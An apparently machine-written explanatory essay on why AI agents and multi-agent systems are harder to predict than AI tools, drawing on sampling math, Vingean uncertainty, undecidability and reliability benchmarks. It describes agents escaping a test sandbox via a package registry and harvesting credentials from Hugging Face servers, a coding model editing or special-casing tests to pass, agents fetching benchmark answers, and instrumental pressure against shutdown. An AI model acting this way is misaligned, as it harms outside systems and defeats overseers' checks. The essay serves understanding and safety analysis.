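# The predictability of AI agents and multi-agent systems compared with AI tools

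## Tools, agents and what it means to predict them

An AI tool performs a bounded operation on request and leaves its user to choose and carry out any further action. An AI agent chooses actions towards some end, observes the results and chooses again, with little step-by-step direction. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another. A common claim in AI safety is that agents are harder to predict than tools, and multi-agent systems harder still. The claim matters because people decide what to let a system do partly by predicting what it will do, but it is more plausible for some meanings of "predict" than for others.

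Suppose a traveller in Vienna has to be in Lisbon by noon on Tuesday. If she uses a route planner, it scores the possible routes and displays the best few, and she picks one and buys the ticket herself. If she instead gives the request to an agent with access to her calendar and bank card, the agent buys a ticket for Monday evening and reserves a hotel. On Monday afternoon the airline cancels the flight. The agent reads the notice, searches again, books an early Tuesday flight from Bratislava, about an hour away by train, and cancels the first hotel night. Nobody told it to consider Bratislava. The traveller may well be pleased with the new booking, but she did not foresee it, and on Monday morning nobody could have foreseen it without knowing that the flight would be cancelled.

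### Tools, autonomous agents and delegates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of a tool when he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the goals of future AI systems. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate results of A and the other actions that scored well.

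A tool and an agent can therefore share nearly all their code. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the execution step wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and he thought this was possible for most or all modern software (whether such a tool would stay a tool has long been disputed). Read literally, though, his agent acts only once. It calculates an action from fixed data, carries it out and ends. That covers buying the first ticket but not the rebooking, which needs new data and another calculation. The agents that companies now build repeat this cycle many times, and much of the difficulty in predicting them comes from the repetition.

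Karnofsky had tried the idea out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, remarking that Google Maps "doesn't drive your car" unless someone hooks the car up to it (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn later returned to the subject with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Their paper, *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, gives two reasons why highly general systems will not fit the tool pattern. One is flexibility. A tool's interface has a fixed set of functions, which cannot cover everything a general system could do, so people will specify tasks in ordinary language, as they do with one another. The other is autonomy. Someone who asks a colleague to run a company does not list each decision in advance. A system that did such work would react to events on its own judgement for long periods, and the people it worked for might know very little about its particular actions.

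Tallinn and Ngo place fully autonomous systems at the opposite extreme from tools. These systems acquire goals in training and pursue them for any length of time, possibly with no human able to veto what they do. Tallinn and Ngo propose a middle category, the delegate, which is an agent that acts flexibly on request but has no lasting goals outside its task. They call the party it serves the principal, which can be a person, an organisation or another AI system. A well-behaved delegate tries to do only what its principal intends, within the scope of the task, and infers that scope from context as a competent human assistant would.

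A delegate asked to book a traveller's trip would stop once it had done so. It would not go on to move her Thursday dentist's appointment, even if that would help her, and Tallinn and Ngo accept losing such help in order to keep a clear boundary. An autonomous system with an ingrained goal of keeping her travel costs low, by contrast, might decline next month's conference on her behalf. The delegate is much easier to predict, because the request determines at least when it acts and what its actions are about. This advantage depends on training actually producing a delegate. Tallinn and Ngo doubt that current methods ensure this, and argue that people would have to keep monitoring and evaluating such systems after release.

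### How a present-day agent works

Most agents today are built around a large language model. The model takes in a text and computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. On its own, this process produces an answer and stops, which makes the model a tool. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how engineers turn the model into an agent by adding standing instructions, a memory, functions it can call, and a loop that connects all this to an outside environment.

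They treat the state of the agent in each round as a bundle of the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved memory, the available functions and the condition of the environment. A round begins when the model generates a text from this state. The surrounding software interprets that text as an action, such as a search for flights on Tuesday morning. The environment returns an observation, in this case a list of flights, and the software incorporates it into a new state, from which the next round starts. The rebooking in the example followed the same process, with a cancellation notice arriving as an observation and the model generating a new search as its next text.

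Engineers call the functions in the loop "tools", which fits the definition above. A flight search performs one bounded operation and leaves its user, in this case a program, to decide what to do next. The loop itself can be short. It is structured much like the "trivial 'master' program" that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in Karnofsky and Tallinn, which repeatedly queries a predictor and acts on the answers.

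An agent can also hand work to other systems. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subordinate is a system that an agent creates or directs to do part of its work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats this pair as the typical hierarchical arrangement between AI agents, in contrast with peers of equal standing. It adds that a subordinate may be a specialist model with no notable agency. If the travel agent sends one subordinate to look for flights and another to look for hotels, it is the orchestrator and acts as their principal. Its own principal is the traveller, who may never learn that the subordinates exist.

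Several recent proposals try to keep such chains within bounds by limiting authority at each link. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines scoped delegation, in which the receiving agent may use only a subset of the delegating party's permissions, and depth-bounded delegation, in which authority can pass through only a fixed number of links. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise requires each transfer to stay within the authority of the party that makes it. Under rules like these, the subordinate agent booking the hotel cannot spend the flight budget. The traveller still doesn't know which hotel it will choose, but she knows something about the most it can cost her, which is sometimes more useful.

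### Five things to predict

Before handing over her bank card, the traveller might want to know the agent's next action, the final outcome, whether the task will succeed, how bad a failure could be, and how the agent will behave in unfamiliar conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts measures from safety-critical engineering that roughly correspond to these five questions.

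The next action can be uncertain even for someone with complete access to the model. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible actions, each of which they treat as a single token. The model scores them 2.5 (look up the order), 1.35 (escalate the case), 1.0 (ask a clarifying question) and −1.0 (deny the request). Software converts the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

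$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly probability is spread across the actions. At $T = 1$ the four actions have probabilities of 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 per cent, and the software draws one of them using a pseudo-random number. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises the chance of looking up the order to 86.9 per cent, and raising it to 2 cuts the chance to 45.3 per cent. If an observer knows all these figures but not the state of the random number generator, their best guess at $T = 1$ is "look up the order", which will be wrong more than a third of the time. Over a longer task with ten independent choices at the same odds, an agent would take the most likely option every time in only about 1 per cent of runs.

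Engineers can remove the random draw by always taking the top-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal explain that this does not make a deployed agent repeatable, because web pages change, functions time out, and servers batch each request with other people's, which can shift the scores enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

These differences need not matter to the traveller if the outcome is the same. The agent may search three airlines in one run and five in another, and get her to Lisbon by noon both times. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure consistency of steps separately from consistency of outcome. For outcomes, they run each task several times, take the share of successful runs $\hat{p}$, and compute $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$. Ten successes in ten runs give 1, and five in ten give 0. Ten failures in ten also give 1, so an agent that never gets her to Lisbon counts as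 perfectly consistent. Because the measure counts only success and failure, the Bratislava flight and a far more expensive one through Frankfurt score the same, though most people would call them different outcomes.

An agent may even make the traveller's arrival in Lisbon more predictable than the route planner does. The planner is certain to display a list, but it does nothing if the airline cancels her flight. An agent that works properly would find her another way to get there, which makes her route harder to predict.

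She may also want odds on this particular trip. She can forecast whether the agent will succeed without knowing how it will do so. One source of odds is the agent's own stated confidence, and Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" only for how good that confidence is. They measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency of success. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of 100 trips an 80 per cent chance of success, about 80 should succeed. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because an agent that put 80 per cent on every trip and succeeded on 80 of 100 would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help her decide which bookings to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how reliably successes get higher confidence than failures.

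A high success rate doesn't show what happens when an agent fails. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), it is common for most of an agent's failures to be benign and a few to be catastrophic.

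Averages can hide rare, severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a constraint and the average severity when it does, with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor breach on 4 trips in 100 scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a grave one on 1 trip in 100, though few travellers would consider the two equivalent. The paper keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters, but multiplying probability by severity hides some of the same information. Limiting the damage is often easier than forecasting it. For example, a spending cap on the card bounds the traveller's loss whatever the agent buys. Tomašev and colleagues ask for stricter controls on actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it.

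Unfamiliar conditions are the hardest of the five to assess. Rabanser and colleagues rerun tasks with simulated faults, reordered data fields, changed date formats or reworded requests, and divide the new success rate by the old one. If the agent completes 90 bookings in 100 normally and 72 after an airline changes its date format, the ratio is 0.8. Such tests cover only the changes their designers thought of, and this set excludes deliberate attacks. A fraudulent booking site, or a strike that closes every airport in Portugal, may make the agent behave in ways that nobody would have expected from a hundred successful runs in an ordinary week.

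### Degrees of agency, and unpredictable tools

The route planner and the booking agent are extreme cases. Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and other AI systems, and treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree with four components: how complex the goals are, how complex the environment is, how well the system adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can work without human supervision. A system can rank high on one component and low on another. For example, a booking agent that had to ask before each payment would be less independent but just as adaptable.

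Some of the components probably matter more for prediction than others. A simple script might check a server every minute and email an engineer when the server goes down. It acts in the world without asking anyone, but anyone who reads its few lines of code can predict what it will do in almost any circumstance, because it hardly adapts. The booking agent's ability to adapt got the traveller to Lisbon, but it also led to the agent's surprising behaviour.

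A system that stops after one answer can still be unpredictable. A chatbot that samples its tokens can give two people different replies to the same question, and a route planner with live traffic data may recommend another road five minutes later. Karnofsky himself acknowledged that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) points out that a very capable planner's best plan would probably be a long series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or typing certain commands, and that nobody could judge the plan without relying on the tool's own summary of where it leads. If that summary is wrong, the user can foresee every step, because she takes them herself, and still be badly mistaken about the result.

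## Why a planner's actions are hard to foresee even when its goal is known

A planner searches through possible sequences of actions and picks one for its expected result. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are $10^{20}$ sequences. Checking a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years, so real planners leave most sequences unexamined. Anyone trying to predict the choice has to know which sequences the planner will consider and how it will score them.

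Knowing a planner's goal rules out most sequences of actions but can still leave many. If only one in a million of the $10^{20}$ possible sequences gets the traveller from Vienna to Lisbon by noon on Tuesday, $10^{14}$ sequences remain, and all of them satisfy her instruction equally well.

A small change in the situation can also lead the agent to choose a different plan. Suppose it looks for the cheapest plan that arrives on time. The cheapest is a Monday evening flight with a hotel night, for €270 in total, and the second cheapest is an early Tuesday flight from Bratislava with a train ticket, for €275. If the Monday fare rises by €10, the agent switches to the second plan. The day and airport change, and a train ticket replaces the hotel night, while the total price rises by only €5.

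This happens whenever a system picks the best of many options. Let $U(a, \theta)$ be the score of plan $a$ in situation $\theta$, and suppose that a change to situation $\theta'$ moves no plan's score by more than $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\left|\max_a U(a,\theta) - \max_a U(a,\theta')\right| \le \varepsilon$$

so the best available score also moves by at most $\varepsilon$. The plan itself has no such stability. A completely different one can take its place if the runner-up was within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. An observer who knows the fares only roughly may therefore forecast the traveller's total cost quite well and still get every booking wrong.

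An agent built on a language model can choose one action per round instead of comparing complete plans, but the environment's responses then multiply the possibilities. If the agent has ten possible actions in each round and each action can meet with any of three responses, twenty rounds can unfold in $30^{20}$ ways, or about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$. This branching is one source of the variation that researchers measure between runs of the same task.

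### Forecasting a better player

The counting argument applies even to a planner of modest ability. Prediction is harder still when the planner is better at the task than the person watching it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, named this difficulty "Vingean uncertainty" after him.

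The online entry *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly which moves Deep Blue would make could play as well as it did by making those moves. Because Deep Blue played better than its programmers, they could not predict its moves exactly. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than its individual moves.

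Chess ratings put a number on this. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is $d$ points above the opponent's has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives $1/(1 + 0.1) \approx 0.91$, or about 91 points from 100 games, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Nothing in the formula refers to the position on the board. Someone who knows only the two ratings can forecast the match well without having any idea how the first game will open.

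*Vingean uncertainty* also compares Deep Blue with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. On each turn, a player facing Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its legal moves. If there are 20 and she has no idea which is best, she can put 5 per cent on each, which is well calibrated but nearly useless. RandomBlue picks its move at random using her probabilities. She therefore makes the same forecast for both machines, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move she thought unlikely is probably a good one she overlooked if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a bad one if RandomBlue does.

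A language-model agent can surprise people in both ways, since it samples its tokens at random but has been trained to produce good results. If the travel agent does something odd, the traveller often can't tell whether it has found a better route or sampled a poor token.

Vinge's argument only rules out foreseeing every move of a better player. A club player can still foresee many of a grandmaster's moves, such as the recapture of a queen. The argument fails in very simple, closed domains where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses. Someone with a copy of a chess program that uses no random numbers can predict all its moves by running the copy, although she can then play as well as the program does. To predict the travel agent this way, she would also need a copy of the airline's booking system.

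Chess is also a favourable case because the program has so few ways to act. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that a top chess program may make moves no human could predict, but will not generally do anything except play chess. Similarly, Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a novice who can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the board. That confidence comes from the program's interface. A user who gives an agent a browser and a bank card loses much of that confidence, and may be unable even to list the agent's options.

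An agent that builds another agent faces the same difficulty. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that the builder has to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, so it has to base its trust on something other than predicting the successor's exact actions.

### Predicting from the goal

A planner's goal may do little to identify its next step, but it can support other useful forecasts. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. One taking the design stance uses its program and assumes that it runs as designed. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for either method, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance, which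 means working out the most rational move given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has. The prediction is the same whether or not the computer really has beliefs or desires.

Dennett (1981) describes the method in *True Believers*. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. With this method, the traveller can make a good conditional forecast on Monday morning without reading any code: if the airline cancels the flight, the agent will look for another way to reach Lisbon by noon. To predict that the agent will choose a route through Bratislava, she would also need to know the fares and timetables it will find.

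Dennett regarded predictions based on a system's goals and information as precarious, though often the most useful ones available. An observer may misjudge the goals or the information, and even together these may not determine a single best move. If there is a best move, the observer may be worse than the machine at finding it, an obstacle that Yudkowsky later named after Vinge.

Some forecasts are possible even when nobody knows the final goal. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping resources and staying in operation. Let $B$ be the set of plans open to the travel agent while it has the bank card, and $C$ the smaller set that remains if the bank blocks the card. Because $C$ is part of $B$,

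$$\max_{a \in C} U(a) \le \max_{a \in B} U(a)$$

for any way $U$ of scoring those plans. Losing the card can't improve the best plan available, and for most goals it makes that plan worse. A planner that looks far enough ahead will therefore tend to avoid getting the card blocked, whether it is booking flights or buying groceries. Being switched off is worse still, because it leaves the planner with no further actions at all.

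The inequality doesn't show how strong these tendencies will be. An agent whose task ends at noon on Tuesday gains nothing by keeping the card until Wednesday, and protecting the card might take more effort than it is worth. The forecast is more convincing for a system with an open-ended goal and a long horizon. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which goes well beyond what the inequality supports.

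Evidence from real systems is hard to interpret. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left an isolated test environment. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, running code on dozens of its servers and harvesting credentials. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will acquire resources such as servers and credentials. But OpenAI had given these agents tasks in exploiting software, with the production safeguards switched off, so stealing credentials was also close to their assigned work.

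### When the goal is misidentified

A prediction based on an agent's goal can be badly wrong if the observer is mistaken about the goal. Suppose someone reversed the sign of Deep Blue's scores, so that it searched for the moves most likely to lose. An opponent who didn't know this would expect to lose and would almost certainly win. The machine's skill makes the opponent's forecast worse, because a weak player trying to lose would sometimes win by accident.

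AI systems have surprised their users in similar ways. One example is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal specification of a task, such as a score or a test, but misses what the people who set the task wanted. The AI company Anthropic reported a case in the system card (a published account of a model's testing) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. According to the passage quoted in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, the model "occasionally resorts to special-casing in order to pass test cases" when working as a coding agent. Most often it wrote code that directly returned the values the tests expected, but sometimes it edited the tests to match its code's output.

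Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that squares numbers, and the tests check only 7 and 12. Code that returns 49 for 7, 144 for 12, and nothing for any other number passes every test. If the agent writes that code, an observer who thinks its goal is to write working code will wrongly expect the function to return 64 for 8.

An agent's past behaviour may not reveal a mistake about its goal. If writing a proper solution is the easiest way to pass the tests, an agent that aims to write working code and one that aims to pass the tests will write much the same thing. Hundreds of ordinary runs can fit both descriptions, and the difference appears only when a proper solution is hard to find. Both descriptions may also be wrong. Behaviour that turns up only occasionally may not come from a stable goal at all, in which case the intentional stance is little help in predicting it.

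*Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes models' cheating to training, which rewards cheating that goes unnoticed, even though neither Anthropic's engineers nor its users asked for it. If that is right, a developer's description of a system's purpose is weak evidence of what the system will do in cases where training rewarded something else.

### What undecidability rules out

Some writers argue that mathematics already rules out predicting advanced AI. They usually rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies the theorem to the property "harm humans". The usual remedy is to consider only restricted classes of programs, which the paper dismisses as useless against a superintelligence.

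Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows how such results work with a program that first solves a puzzle and then opens a safe. Take any program $M$, and build a new program $Q$ that runs $M$ to the end and then opens the safe. $Q$ opens the safe exactly when $M$ eventually halts. A method that could tell, for every program, whether it ever opens the safe could therefore tell whether any program halts, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no method can do that. (Rice's theorem is strictly about the function a program computes, but the same construction works for actions taken along the way.)

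One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved or disproved that conjecture since the eighteenth century.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, but his own proof is different. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. This is Vinge's argument again, and it too applies only to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance and that people can often foresee the overall outcome. He nevertheless concludes that completely safe AI will always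 be impossible. That doesn't follow, because a system can be safe in some respect without anyone knowing what it will do next.

Kang and Kim explain that the appeal to undecidability is mistaken because the theorems don't rule out proving a particular program safe. They show only that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. A proof that one program is safe usually relies on an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step the program can take, and excludes a violation.

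A spending cap is a simple example. Let $s$ be the total in euros that the travel agent has spent, and suppose that the payment software approves a payment $p$ only if $s + p \le 500$. At the start $s = 0$. Every approved payment leaves $s$ at 500 or less, and a refused payment leaves it unchanged. So we can prove, without predicting any of the agent's bookings, that $s$ never exceeds 500 in any of the $10^{20}$ sequences the agent might follow.

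*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) rejects this reply and argues that Rice's theorem applies even to a single program. That seems mistaken. For one fixed program, the correct answer is either "yes" or "no", and a program that prints that word and stops decides the question. People may never have a proof of which answer is right, since, as Kang and Kim note, some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given formal theory. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* itself accepts that a particular sorting algorithm's running time can be proved.

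Undecidable cases may also be rare among programs that nobody designed to cause trouble. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions and found that about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for only 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", but warns that random programs are no guide to how deployed agents behave. An agent that benefits from getting past a checker might well write adversarial programs.

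A checker can also avoid the problem by rejecting anything it can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which accepts an operating system kernel extension only after proving it safe, and so rejects some harmless programs.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state they can reach. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify general AI infallibly, completely and in reasonable time, but grants that exhaustive search would settle the question for any fixed, finite system. Even chess, by his estimate, has about $10^{44}$ positions. For an actual agent, the size of the search is probably a more serious obstacle than undecidability, and an invariant is valuable because it avoids the search.

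Rice's theorem covers every kind of program, including route planners, so it doesn't explain well why agents should be harder to predict than tools. How engineers build a particular system matters more. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a chosen standard. They conclude that developers should build a guarantee of alignment into the architecture from the start, including a constraint that forces the system to halt after finitely many steps.

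Even a valid proof covers only what its authors have described. The cap doesn't stop the agent from spending €480 on a useless ticket, and proving anything stronger would require a formal definition of a sensible booking, which nobody has. Kang and Kim add that the deployed system has to match the one in the proof. If the traveller's browser has a second card saved, the agent can spend money that the payment software never counts. The test environment in the July incident had a gap of this kind. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out through the package registry, a component with limited internet access that the environment's controls did not fully cover.

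## How much agents vary from run to run, and how they fail

A proof can establish that an agent never exceeds a spending cap, but people can learn most other things about an agent only by running it more than once. Suppose a company tests two booking agents on the same ten trips. Agent A always books eight of them correctly and always fails on the other two, both of which involve a night train. Agent B has an 80 per cent chance of success on every trip, independently of earlier runs. Both average 80 per cent, so a table of average scores would rank them equal.

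If someone picks one of the ten trips at random and runs it five times, agent A succeeds all five times with probability 0.80, because it always succeeds on eight of the trips and always fails on the other two. For agent B the probability is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. If one success in five is enough, A's probability is still 0.80, but B's rises to $1 - 0.2^5$, or more than 0.999. A company that can check each booking and try again might therefore prefer B. A traveller with only one attempt has the same odds with either agent if she knows nothing about her trip, but with A she can find out beforehand whether it is one of the two that fail.

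### Where the variation comes from

The random draw among tokens is the best-known source of variation, and in principle the easiest to remove. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the draw can be repeated if the model, its input, the settings, the numerical environment and the state of the random number generator all stay the same. They list several other sources of variation that a fixed random seed doesn't control.

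Rounding is one cause of variation between runs. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on which other requests are in the same batch, so the model's scores can shift slightly. That shift can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Near-ties may be rare, but a long run contains thousands of tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. People who run their own servers can control some of this, but customers of hosted models usually can't.

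The software around the model also changes the model's input from run to run. It may retrieve different documents or include a memory of last week's trip. A timeout can trigger a retry or switch the agent to a fallback, and a flight search at noon may return different fares from the same search at nine. Hydari and Iqbal suggest a separate remedy for each source of variation, such as freezing the retrieved documents and replaying recorded tool results. A company can do this in a test, but the traveller's agent needs current fares.

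Many of these differences are harmless, as when two runs word a plan differently but make the same function call. But if the calls differ, the difference may affect the rest of the agent's task, whereas a chatbot's user just gets a differently worded answer.

### Errors over many steps

A common argument for expecting long tasks to fail is a short calculation. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a task has 100 steps, the chance that every step is right is

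$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The calculation makes the strong assumption that errors are independent. The agent might instead misread the date format in one task in a hundred, get every step of that task wrong, and make no other mistakes. It would then get 99 per cent of steps right, and also 99 per cent of whole tasks. At the other extreme, it might make exactly one error in every run, at a random step. Accuracy of 99 per cent per step is therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 99 per cent of runs being free of errors.

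The calculation also treats every error as fatal. An agent that enters the wrong airport code, reads the error message and corrects the code has lost a step but not the task. If it repairs half its errors before they do damage, the chance of finishing 100 steps without an unrepaired one rises to about 61 per cent, and if it repairs nine in ten, to about 90 per cent. It can only repair errors that it notices and can still undo, which rules out most mistakes with a non-refundable ticket. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, expect variation to accumulate over a run unless something actively corrects it, and they note that actions in the real world are often irreversible. (An error may also become the input of another agent, which has no reason to suspect it.)

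So the 37 per cent figure is a poor forecast for any particular agent, and someone has to test an agent on long tasks to find out how often it completes them.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks require web browsing, working with files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26.

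Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score leaves out safety and averages the other three:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{Con}} + R_{\text{Pred}} + R_{\text{Rob}}\right)$$

Consistency combines outcomes, steps and resources such as cost and time. For outcomes, the team averages $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the agent's success rate on a task. Agent A either always succeeds or always fails on a given trip, so it scores 1. Agent B succeeds in 80% of its runs on each trip, so over a long series of runs it scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. With only five runs per trip, B's expected score is about 0.49, because five runs often agree by chance. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, so the published scores are probably a little too high for inconsistent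 agents.

For steps, the team compares how often each type of action occurs and the order of the actions. Suppose one run searches for flights, then hotels, then pays, and another searches for hotels, then flights, then pays. Each type of action occurs equally often in both runs, so they score 1 on frequency. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three positions, so they score 0.33 on order.

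Predictability depends on the agent's confidence $c_i$ in each result $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The team uses the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and discrimination:

$$R_{\text{Pred}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

If agents A and B both state 80 per cent confidence on every trip, both are perfectly calibrated and both score 0.84. Agent A could score 1 by stating 100 per cent on the eight easy trips and 0 per cent on the two with night trains. Agent B can't score above 0.84 if it has to state its confidence before it starts, because nothing about a trip shows in advance whether the run will fail. The Princeton team asks for confidence after the agent has finished, when it might still find a mistake by checking its work.

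Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives results for all 15 agents:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of action types | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency of resource use | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to reworded requests | 0.76 | 0.96 |
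| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

These figures replace those in an earlier preprint, whose formula for the outcome measure mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded four times in five or two times in five. Agent B would have averaged 0.33 under that formula, compared with 0.49 under the corrected one. The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers during the test, and some went straight to a website that hosted a copy. The team blocked the common copies and removed the answers from a file that the agents could open.

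Agents that can solve a task often don't solve it on every run. They choose similar types of action from run to run, but vary more in the order they take them. Repeated failure also counts as consistent, so the least accurate agent on the list, which solves 16.7 per cent of tasks, has the fifth-highest consistency of outcomes, at 0.80.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the list scores only 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance level.

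Larger models generally do better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller models are often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Their main finding is that two years of model releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. This comparison deserves less weight than the separate measures because accuracy and reliability are scored on different scales.

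A weak agent already scores about 0.7 for reliability, partly because it fails consistently and partly because most models cope well with the simulated faults. This leaves the score little room to rise. The low figures for discrimination and for consistency of outcomes don't depend on that comparison.

The study also can't fully separate the sources of variation. The team set the temperature to zero to remove random sampling, but reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer, don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults. GAIA tasks also require browsing the web, which changes over time. The team ran each benchmark with only one version of the software around the model, and another version might give different results.

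Some newer models also vary a lot on hard tasks. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild a circuit after experimenting on its pins, with two runs for each of 18 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed five tasks in both runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed six. On the same task, GPT-6 Astra's scores differed between runs by an average of 15.4 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 16.0. With guidance about the circuit's function, these gaps shrank to 11.0 and 7.1 points. Two weaker models had small gaps only because they scored near zero both times.

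Average scores can hide this kind of variation. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a set of operations research tasks gave similar average pass rates, with a standard deviation of at most 0.065 at each difficulty level. Agent B's average over 100 trips would also typically move by only about 4 percentage points between runs, even though any given trip has a one in five chance of failing.

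### Repeated tool-calling runs

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looked more closely at which parts of a run vary. Yagubyan had six models each do 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting, ten times, for 1,140 runs in all. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so the differences came from the models and the servers running them. The temperature was left at 1, the usual default.

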